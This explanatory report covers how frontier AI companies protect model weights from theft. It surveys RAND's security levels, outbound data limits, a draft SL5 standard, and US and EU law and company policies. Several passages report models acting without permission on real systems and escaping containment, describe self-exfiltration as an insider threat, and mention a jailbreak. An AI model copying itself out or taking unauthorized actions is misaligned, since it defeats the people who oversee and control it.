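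At SL3, the defender assumes the attacker already has something valuable, such as an employee's login or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The main defense is to reduce the number of places where an attack could start. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight, because capable states have a steady supply of unknown flaws.

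From SL4 on, software alone no longer counts as protection at critical points. If a program limits how much data can leave a server, an attacker who takes over the server can change the program, so the company has to build the limit into a cable or a chip. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet SL4's storage rules.

At SL5, the weights are also disconnected from the outside world, except for the copies that serve customers. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

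RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5 and that some of its measures might take years. According to SecurityWeek, RAND thought the necessary measures could take five years. They include hardware that uses the weights without releasing them, and separate isolated networks for training and research. The lower levels need less new technology, and many organizations already had many of those measures in place. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but a company that needs a high level within a few years should start on the slowest measures early.

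### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

Because a thief needs only one copy, a company at SL3 stores its weights in a few central places, for example one each for training, research and customer service. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve making another full copy. Centralization mainly reduces the number of places to guard, because a popular model still needs hundreds of working copies.

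A company can also plant a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open it sets off an alarm. Such traps are controversial, and many experts think they don't work.

A narrow interface lets people use the weights through a few approved functions without giving them direct access to the weights. RAND suggests three ways to do this at SL3.

In the first approach, the security team approves each function that uses the weights. Customers get a function that takes text and returns text. Researchers who fine-tune the model get one function that passes data forward through it and another that passes the corrections back. Reviewers have to be careful because a function that looks harmless can still leak the weights. For example, if a function returns any single weight on request, a thief can request all trillion of them one by one.

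With the second kind of access, researchers may run any code, but the server limits how much data they get back. With the third, they work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room where guards keep out storage devices. RAND would give the second kind to at most 100 people and the third to at most 50, and would let only 20 make copies.

The experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the company limited access to a few tens of people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Narrow interfaces make the number less important because people can do more of their work without direct access. However, researchers would need new tools, because many popular ones for debugging models or studying how they work give the user full access to the weights.

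At SL4, the interface is simple, special-purpose hardware that passes on requests and answers and cannot run other programs, but it does not stop distillation.

### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, no employee can carry out a sensitive action alone. RAND's framework includes this rule from SL3 upward for any change to the code that protects the weights. The rule also helps against outsiders, since a hacker with one stolen login can't carry out a sensitive action alone either.

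Suppose 50 people have access to the weights, and a foreign intelligence service has a 1% chance of recruiting each of them. If these chances are independent, the service recruits at least one person with a probability of

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The probability that an intelligence service recruits at least two people is about 9%. If the company reduces the group to 20 people, the probability of recruiting at least one falls to 18%, and the probability of recruiting at least two falls to just under 2%. The real benefit would be smaller, because a service chooses its targets and can use its first recruit to find a second.

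Shortcuts are the usual weakness of a two-person approval rule. Some programming tools, for example, let an engineer force a change through without approval. An attacker with several stolen logins could also propose a malicious change from one account and approve it from another overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours to let more people see the change and block it. The rule is hardest to evade if the company splits the decryption key between two people, so that neither can unlock the weights alone.

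### Vetting and monitoring insiders

At SL3, the company checks every employee's background and, every six months, screens those with access to the weights. It also trains staff to report suspicious behavior. According to a US Defense Department study that RAND cites, in almost 40% of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

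SL4 adds a stricter program for people with direct access, modeled on the US program for personnel who work with nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. The company also runs occasional integrity tests. It is unclear how well these tests identify dishonest people, but some have been shown to deter misconduct. At SL5, people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards or similar protection, because a state can threaten an honest employee.

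Vetting has limits because foreign agents can hide which country they work for and adapt their story to an employee's beliefs. For instance, an employee who wants AI companies to be more open might think they are helping a transparency campaign. A background check that looks for debts or foreign loyalties would not identify this person as a risk.

### Confidential computing

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Anyone who controls the computer can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area in the processor that even the computer's administrators cannot read.

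The protected area generates its own key and never releases it. The company encrypts the weights with this key, so they cannot be read anywhere else. The protected area runs only programs that the company has audited and signed. A signed program decrypts the weights, calculates an answer and outputs only the answer.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technology was important, but it was not ready for production on AI chips in mid-2024. The available versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip. Even an audited program can contain a flaw that leaks data, and the owner of the weights has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

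For SL5, RAND proposes putting the weights inside a tamperproof device that can run and fine-tune the model but has no function for outputting the weights. Organizations already keep some of their most sensitive encryption keys in similar devices, called hardware security modules. RAND knew of no such device built for AI models. A large model needs many chips, so the devices would have to exchange data very quickly without giving an attacker a way in.

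### Limits on outgoing data

If an attacker gets past all these measures, a limit on outgoing data can still prevent or delay the theft. It works because a large model's weights are much bigger than anything its users need to receive.

A model with 1 trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second, it leaves in

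1.6 × 10^13 / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

If the hardware limits outbound data to 1 gigabyte an hour, stealing 2,000 gigabytes of weights takes 2,000 hours, which gives the security team about 83 days to notice the theft.

A thief can shorten this time by copying less data. Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces the file to a quarter of its size, and models still perform fairly well. RAND adds that even part of a model, such as a quarter of the weights, might provide dangerous abilities, especially if the model uses a mixture of experts. The last column of the table applies RAND's example limit for SL4, which is 5% of the size of the weights per year. For this model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 11 megabytes an hour.

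| What the thief takes | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabyte an hour | At 100 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 83 days | 20 years |
| A 4-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 21 days | 5 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit version | 125 gigabytes | Under 2 minutes | 5 days | 15 months |

RAND advises companies to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. On that assumption, a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour delays the theft of this model by only about eight days.

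A low limit on outgoing data is hard to maintain because it also restricts what the company can send to customers. Suppose the company runs 500 copies of the model, and each produces 2,000 tokens a second across all its users. At about 4 bytes of text per token, the copies send out 14.4 gigabytes an hour, so a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour would cut off most customers. If the limit were just high enough to serve them all, a thief who took over the whole connection could remove the full file in under six days and the 4-bit version in about a day and a half.

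But customers would notice if their service stopped, so a thief might use only 1% of the traffic, and would then need nearly five months to steal the 4-bit version. A company can also reduce legitimate traffic by compressing text and sending only the final answer instead of the model's full reasoning. Images and video use far more capacity, so a company that sells them has to set a higher limit.

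Researchers need much less output. RAND suggests allowing each of up to 50 researchers 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need about 167 years to copy out the full weights file, and all 50 together would need ten months to copy out the 4-bit version.

The experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful. Judging by the figures, the answer depends on the use, as a strict limit is practical for a research facility but not for a busy public service.

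A thief with access to ten sites can weaken a limit on network traffic by taking a tenth of the file from each, which reduces the time needed from 83 days to about eight. The limit also does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, and it does little to protect algorithmic insights, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a separate set of five security levels.

### Suppliers

Even a company that makes no mistakes depends on other companies' software and equipment. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers used one supplier's software to reach Microsoft, Intel and several US government departments. Thieves who took data on 110 million customers of the retailer Target got into its network through the heating and ventilation system. States can go further, as when the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to the secrets of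 dozens of countries for decades.

At SL3, the company keeps a list of all the software on its devices and requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to match its own level of security. At SL4, it has specialists audit the code in its hardware and allows only approved applications on sensitive devices. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it relies on so many other packages. The company would have to secure all of those packages or write its own. At SL5, software has to come from the company itself or an extremely reliable source, such as a national security agency.

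These rules are hardest to apply to AI chips. Few companies can design competitive chips, and an AI developer cannot inspect every circuit in tens of thousands of them. It can test a sample, but a saboteur might alter only a few chips, which the sample could miss.

### Physical isolation

An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside. At SL5, data can leave it only on physical media, after several people have reviewed it. RAND would allow 50 gigabytes a month in total. A thief who disguised the weights as legitimate data and used the whole allowance each month would need ten months to remove the 4-bit version of the example model.

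Armed guards protect the site, and staff regularly inspect every device for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden transmitters. The rooms also need shielding, because electronic equipment gives off radio signals that can reveal what it is processing. Spies have collected such signals for decades, and the US government calls its countermeasures TEMPEST.

Isolation makes an attack slower and riskier, but people still have to repair machines and bring in updates. In the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear program, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the facility. The mechanic reportedly carried in malicious software on a USB device.

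### Independent testing

A company can find some of these weaknesses by paying specialists to attack it. At SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and source code, and an employee's login. At SL4, the team also needs experience with foreign intelligence services. The company places a harmless program beside the weights, and the program repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact the internet, which it can do only if the isolation is flawed.

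The testers examine each independent layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. If four layers each had a 30% chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all four would fail in 0.8% of attacks. But if one administrator could switch off three of them, an attacker who recruited that administrator would have a 30% chance of success.

Testing can reveal a hole but cannot prove that none remains. Even a well-funded team cannot imitate an OC5 operation.

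### A draft standard for SL5

RAND described what SL5 should achieve but left much of the engineering unspecified. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements that a company could give to its architects, chip suppliers and personnel department. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025. About 100 technical specialists contributed, including security engineers from frontier AI companies and people from government. The acknowledgments list the heads of security at OpenAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, as well as a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, although contributors do not necessarily endorse the text.

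The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. It mainly concerns a company that is close to automating AI research, so that its best model is worth more for internal work than for sale. This focus avoids the problem of serving customers over the internet. The company decides which models need SL5 protection, and these are the "covered models". The standard aims to protect the weights, research software, the data that goes into the models and the answers that come out. It also aims to prevent sabotage, which could ruin a model without anyone stealing it. It treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the facility as a threat too, but leaves specific measures against this to a later version.

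The draft contains 43 controls, written as additions to a widely used catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency. This saves work for organizations that already follow the catalogue. Companies would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions of the draft will map in detail.

The proposed design starts with an isolated SL5 network for developing, training and using models internally. Within it, one or more "Weight Enclaves" contain the covered models and every machine that works directly with their weights. An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so engineers must write and try out programs in the wider SL5 network, where AI models can also run research experiments in confined environments.

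Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The proposal gives no number, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and on how long the company wants a theft to take. Each enclave must be in a single facility, with no direct network connection to another enclave. Staff must carry any transfer that exceeds the limit on encrypted media. These restrictions could prevent companies from training one model across several data centres as they do now. A speculative solution in the proposal is for staff to exchange training updates on disks once a day.

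Other parts of the SL5 network may connect distant offices. Each connection needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

The buildings would follow part of the US government's rules for rooms where officials handle highly sensitive intelligence. They would have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and double doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones would be prohibited inside, as would windows unless a safety code requires them. Systems that process covered models would go in shielded racks that reduce the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

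The standard sorts personnel into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must always be present. At least one person from the highest level must take part in approving any operation on the weights. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

AI chips must protect model weights even if an attacker controls the host computer. Each chip must itself control which parts of its memory the host can read, encrypt the data it sends to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Current products do not do all of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and their makers do not claim protection from physical attacks.

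An attacker might also combine several approved operations in an order that leaks data, even if each is harmless alone. One possible solution is a chip that accepts operations only in an approved sequence. Another is for the company to merge small operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole.

Incoming data needs checks too, because an attacker can hide instructions or corrupted examples in it. The company has to hold all external data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review suspicious items. According to the paper, however, current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

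### Why the slow measures come first

The first version of the standard focuses on measures with long lead times, because a company cannot add them once a threat becomes urgent. Adding shielding to a finished data centre may mean rebuilding it. Chip designers have to include security features, which take years to develop, before they send a design to the factory. A company also needs time to build a vetting department.

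The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. A company would pay for buildings and chips now but postpone the rules that slow daily work until it needs them. The plan depends on chip makers as much as on AI companies, and the task force lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question. MATS, a research training program, reports that Thiergart's team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier companies.

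The draft is weak on outside checks, because the company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies that a facility complies. The draft itself asks whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Costs and lost productivity

Public estimates of the cost are rough. RAND gives part of it as staff numbers, recommending a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's workforce, whichever is larger, at SL3, and about 100 people or more at SL4. Under the 5% rule, a company with 3,000 employees would need 150 people. If each cost 500,000 dollars a year, the team would cost 75 million dollars a year, roughly what Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 for the computation in one training run of 10^26 operations.

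A large developer can afford that. Shielded buildings, guards and special hardware would add much more to the cost, but neither RAND nor the draft standard estimates how much. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment.

Slower research may be a bigger problem than the expense of security. In *Security*, a talk she gave before the draft standard appeared, Thiergart (2025) argued that strict compartmentalization, as in secret government programs, would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Under this system, employees know only what they need for their own task, so a researcher may never hear about a colleague's useful result. She added that government clearances take too long, that many technical employees are not US citizens, and that few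 engineers would move to a remote data centre.

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures of this kind, with widely varying estimates of both costs and benefits. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by allowing faster experiments outside the enclaves, but a company that adopts SL5 could still fall behind competitors that do not. In her talk, Thiergart suggested that governments could offer cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level.

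### Whether companies need the government

Companies can install output limits, isolate their networks and restrict which programs run without government help. Vetting and monitoring employees is harder. A private employer can ask applicants to fill out a form modeled on the one for US security clearances, and can interview them and their references. But it can use only sources legally open to private companies, so it may miss a connection that an intelligence agency knows about. State privacy laws, including those of California and Illinois, may also restrict how closely it monitors employees.

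Sales of some equipment are also restricted. Only the US government and its contractors can buy encryption devices with the NSA's highest certification or chips from the government's trusted-supplier program.

RAND concluded that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Thiergart likewise said that SL5, unlike the lower levels, needs industry and government to work together. In the later draft standard, she and her co-authors treat this as an open question. They describe their personnel rules as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but say that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, Sella Nevo goes further and proposes a national, government-backed sprint to SL5.

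The former Anthropic employee also thinks government help is probably necessary but risky, and favors a partnership between companies and the state. A government that helps protect a model may want a say in who can use it. It may also demand that foreign researchers lose access, which would hurt companies that depend on them.

The case for government help is strong for vetting, because companies cannot lawfully buy access to intelligence files. It is weaker for most of the engineering, because a company that waited for a public program before designing its buildings or negotiating with chip makers would lose the years that the draft standard is meant to save.

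### Whether a model in daily use can withstand a state

RAND judged in 2024 that standard products and practices could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its experts disagreed about whether anything could. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others said that no system could ever significantly obstruct an OC5 operation. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on companies' safety policies, notes a similar debate about whether companies can stop states at all, and for how long.

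Sceptics can point out that a state can keep trying. Suppose it has a 5% chance of stealing the weights in any month. Over two years, its chance of success is

1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

If better security reduces the monthly chance of theft to 1%, the chance over two years falls to about 21%. That is still high for a model that could help cause a catastrophe, but delaying a theft makes it less valuable. Thiergart made a similar argument about containing dangerous AI systems. She thinks no one can contain a superhuman system indefinitely, but that strong containment could give people time to find better solutions.

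Attackers have fewer opportunities against a model that stays inside an isolated facility than against one that serves the public. Thiergart asked whether a company could keep running a model at all under SL5. The draft standard allows this for internal work. For a public service, RAND's answer depends on the tamperproof devices, which did not exist when RAND wrote its report.

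## What the law requires for the security of weights, and what developers do

Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three US state laws requires a developer to reach a particular security level. The state laws require large frontier developers to describe their own practices and follow them. The AI Act requires "adequate" protection, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Some developers promise more than the law requires, but their promises rarely cover attacks by a national government that deliberately targets the company.

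### Describing and following one's own practices

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to AGORA's copy of the law. This covers theft and sabotage by either employees or outsiders. The clause lists no security measures, not even encryption, and does not mention criminals or states. A company could write that it relies on multifactor login, encrypted storage and its cloud provider's guards, which is roughly RAND's SL1, and comply as long as it did all three. A competitor that promised to have two people approve every copy of its weights would break the law if an engineer skipped the second approval even once.

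The words "modification or transfer" do not cover an intruder who runs the model on the company's own machines without copying it. They also do not cover training methods and other algorithmic insights, which a thief could use to build new models.

The clause applies only to large frontier developers, so SB 53 does not require a well-funded laboratory with low revenue to disclose anything about how it protects its weights.

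SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk strengthens the clause somewhat. It covers risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The word "storage" suggests that badly guarded weights can themselves be a catastrophic risk if a thief could foreseeably use them to cause a disaster. A company that falsely claimed its weights were safe from foreign intelligence services could therefore violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

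New York and Illinois use the same clause about unreleased weights. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that New York copied its framework requirements from California. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" weight security, while the New York State Senate's text requires detail on how the developer "handles" it. The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording, but from 2028 an auditor will check whether the company does what it describes.

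The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had stronger wording. It required large developers to implement a protocol with reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, including access by sophisticated actors. The March 2026 amendment replaced that wording with California's clause.

### Adequate protection in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A provider with inadequate security therefore breaks the law even if it has described that security honestly. The Act does not define "adequate". A recital, which explains the law but is not binding by itself, mentions model theft and accidental leaks, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets.

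The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is more specific. Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that states which attackers their measures should stop. The goal must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and take account of the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

The first two groups correspond to RAND's OC3 class, which SL3 should stop. The security goal must cover states only if the provider expects them to attack. A company whose model could help a government break into foreign networks can hardly claim that it does not expect governments to want the weights. But the company writes its own goal, and the Code does not specify how capable a state it must plan for.

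An appendix lists measures for reaching the goal. The table matches some of them to the lowest RAND level with a similar measure.

| Measure in the Code | RAND level |
|---|---|
| Multifactor login; encryption of stored weights | SL1 |
| A register of every device and place where the company stores weights | SL2 |
| Security reviews of software that can access the weights; limits on its output; few people with direct access; background checks | SL3 |
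| Confidential computing; integrity tests of staff | SL4 |

The Code's list of measures reaches SL4 in places but omits some that RAND recommends from SL3 upward. It does not require two people to approve sensitive actions, nor does it require suppliers with access to sensitive material to match the company's security. The list also sets few numerical requirements. It requires encryption of at least 256-bit strength and a check at least every six months of who has access to the weights. But the Code sets no maximum for the number of people with direct access or for the amount of data that may leave a server.

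The Code pairs each measure on the list with an objective, such as preventing unauthorized access to weights in use, and signatories may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". Signatories can also introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable.

The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, and signatories must reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out of the company. One way is to run it in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to other systems. Signatories must also check training data for tampering. The state laws have no comparable list of measures, but the frameworks they require must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight.

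For each model, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that states the Security Goal, the security measures in place and how they meet the goal, including how far they follow international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance but does not require a RAND level. The signatory may redact its report only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office should see details that a company would remove from a public framework in California.

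Companies do not have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 55 still applies to any Meta model above the threshold, but the company has to show in its own way that its protection is adequate.

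### Stronger and narrower rules that did not last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government who owned and possessed the weights, and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. They also had to report how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats. The order set no minimum security standard, but the government could have used these reports to compare companies and warn those with the weakest security. None of the state laws requires a similar report to officials.

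California's SB 1047 would have directly required a developer to put in place, before training began, reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. The protections would have had to be appropriate to the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", a term for well-resourced hacking groups that often work for states.

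If SB 1047 had become law, a court could have asked after a theft whether the company's protection was reasonable, and might have used RAND's security levels as evidence. A theft by a state would not by itself have meant that the company lost the case, since even reasonable protection can fail. Under SB 53, a court has to start from what the company promised.

A third rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have limited where companies could send their weights. The Biden administration published it in January 2025. It added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list of controlled exports, so companies would have needed a license to send them abroad, with exceptions for some companies from the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The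 administration said that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Export licensing could have kept companies from storing weights in countries where theft was more likely. It would have done less to stop a hacker from copying weights from a server in California, because a hacker would ignore the licensing requirement.

| Rule | Duty concerning weights | Does it set a minimum? |
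|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Describe practices and follow them | No |
| EU AI Act | Provide adequate protection | Yes, but only a general standard |
| EU Code of Practice | Plan for non-state attackers and insiders, and meet listed objectives | Yes, for signatories |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Report who holds the weights and how they are protected | No |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Provide reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | Yes, but only a general standard |
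| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | Obtain a license before sending weights abroad | No general security level |

### The June 2026 directive on foreign access

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls for a different purpose, restricting who could use a model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

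The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found only a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. Nobody alleged that anyone had stolen the weights.

The distinction matters because US export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but doesn't see the weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release. Giving someone the weights probably is a release, because the weights are the working model. The directive may therefore have had a firmer legal basis for foreign employees who worked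 directly with the weights than for customers.

The export rules do not treat sharing a program's executable version with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but by analogy that possibility would not turn access to the model into a release of its technology.

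The restrictions lasted 18 days. Mondaq reports that the government let a limited group of vetted users back into Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, challenged the directive in court, but Anthropic did not. The government was able to make a company stop offering a model within hours, without setting any standard for protecting its weights.

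### When open weights end the duty

Security duties generally end when a developer publishes a model's weights. The state laws cover only unreleased weights, and the AI Diffusion Rule did not control published ones. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model from its export controls, because foreign buyers could already download a more powerful model.

The EU's exemption follows the same reasoning. The Code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. Otherwise, a signatory must protect a model until it publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so a retired model that the company still stores remains covered.

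If a company releases the world's strongest closed model in January and an open-weight model overtakes it in every respect in July, the company may then drop the Code's security measures for the older model. Stolen weights could still reveal the techniques behind that model, but they would give a thief little capability that the open-weight model doesn't already provide.

The exemption is harder to apply when neither model is better at everything. Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking abilities of Mythos would not be enough to exempt Mythos if Mythos was still stronger in biology. The Code does not explain how to compare such models. Read literally, it would also exempt weaker closed models if a thief posted a leading company's weights online, because a better model would then be publicly available for download.

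Until it publishes the weights, an open-weight developer has the same duties as a closed one. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from its technical documentation requirements, but not those with systemic risk. A signatory must also decide that a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, so it should not publish a dangerous model just to avoid the cost of securing it. Khawam argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

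### What five developers have promised

The law leaves so much to companies that their own policies largely determine how well they are supposed to protect model weights. Companies revise these policies often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Developer | Policy | Attackers or security level | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | Criminals, industrial spies, most insiders, and states that do not single out the company | States that target the company; insiders with access to systems that process the weights |
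| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | A list of controls for models with "High" capability | Any class of attacker; the security standard for "Critical" capability |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3, September 2025 | RAND levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on the model's abilities | SL5 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Protection against hacking and theft | Any class of attacker |
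| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | A "motivated non-state actor" | States |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. It recommends SL2 for models that give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is low for the first group of models because it is not designed to stop criminal groups or insiders. Google DeepMind argues that one company's security does much less good unless the rest of the industry adopts similar measures. This argument holds if competitors have equally dangerous models, but not for a company that is months ahead.

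The insiders Anthropic excludes are the employees who could most easily take the weights. Anthropic signed the Code of Practice, which requires its Security Goal to cover insider threats. It could satisfy the Code by planning for insiders with less access, or by following stricter rules in its compliance documents than in its voluntary policy. Version 2.2 alone does not show which approach it takes.

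OpenAI's policy lists layers of defense, access controls and independent security audits, among other measures, but does not specify which attackers they should be able to stop. Meta's policy is less specific. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promises protection against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition would allow Meta to reject a measure because it cost too much or slowed work down.

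Some companies already use measures from the higher RAND levels. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it said they included more than 100 security controls, among them two-person approval and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. These resemble RAND's recommendations for SL3 and SL4. But a company that has adopted only some of a level's measures cannot claim to meet that level, since an attacker will look for the missing ones.

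### What changed in 2026

Anthropic made the largest change to its public commitments with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In explaining the change, the company cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require government help. Zhu found that Anthropic also used this revision to move its commitments on security audits into a compliance document.

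Anthropic now sets out its aims in a separate plan, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists security first among the areas where the company needs to improve "quickly and dramatically". It defines security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. Because the roadmap is public, outsiders can see whether the company meets its goals. But missing a goal would probably not violate SB 53 unless Anthropic also includes that goal in its framework under that law.

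The need for better security grew during the year. In August, Anthropic disclosed in a 186-page risk report that it had developed but not released a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anyone who stole the model's weights would have a model that no customer could buy. Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months.

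That same month, the company responded to several incidents in which its models had acted without permission on real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a misconfigured test environment run by another company had given the models internet access in three of them. In a fourth, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, and the model then took a series of unauthorized actions.

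ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic planned changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, as well as new rules for outside testers. Anthropic also assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people or more at SL4. But product engineers may not be security specialists, and Anthropic moved them after models escaped containment rather than after a break-in by a thief.

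Limiting outgoing data slows both hackers trying to steal a model's weights and a model trying to copy itself. Other defenses help with only one of these problems. A stricter sandbox does not stop an administrator from stealing the weights, for example, and a model can exploit a software flaw even if all staff have passed background checks.

xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its promise to stop non-state attackers has become stronger or weaker.

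### What outsiders have been able to check

Independent gradings mostly assess what companies write. Stelling and colleagues grade weight security together with other safeguards in their score for treating risks. The AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, gave no company more than a C+ overall in July 2025 and had no separate category for security.

People with inside knowledge have been more direct, though they offer less evidence that others can check. The former member of Anthropic's security team argued that AI companies were not on track to secure their weights. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state hackers. Neither account is a test of a company's defenses. A company that commissions such a test has good reason to keep the details secret, because they would show an attacker where to start. It could still publish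 the level of attacker the testers imitated, how long the test lasted and whether the testers reached the weights.

The Code of Practice does not guarantee an independent test either. Signatories need regular outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and then only "as appropriate". The AI Office should receive any available report of these reviews, subject to confidentiality agreements.

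Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information about a provider's security practices, whether or not the provider signed the Code. It could ask how many people can copy the weights, when outsiders last tested the defenses, and whether the Security Goal covers attacks by states. A written answer would still be the company's own account, but the Commission could compare it with other companies' answers and ask for evidence.

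This work requires specialists. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people in a statement published with the chapter. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the rules for systemic risk. If the number of models above 10^25 operations grows as forecast, the same staff may have to examine many more companies.

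The table compares what the law requires, what the five policies above promise and what outsiders have confirmed.

| Attackers | Required | Promised | Independently confirmed in public |
|---|---|---|---|
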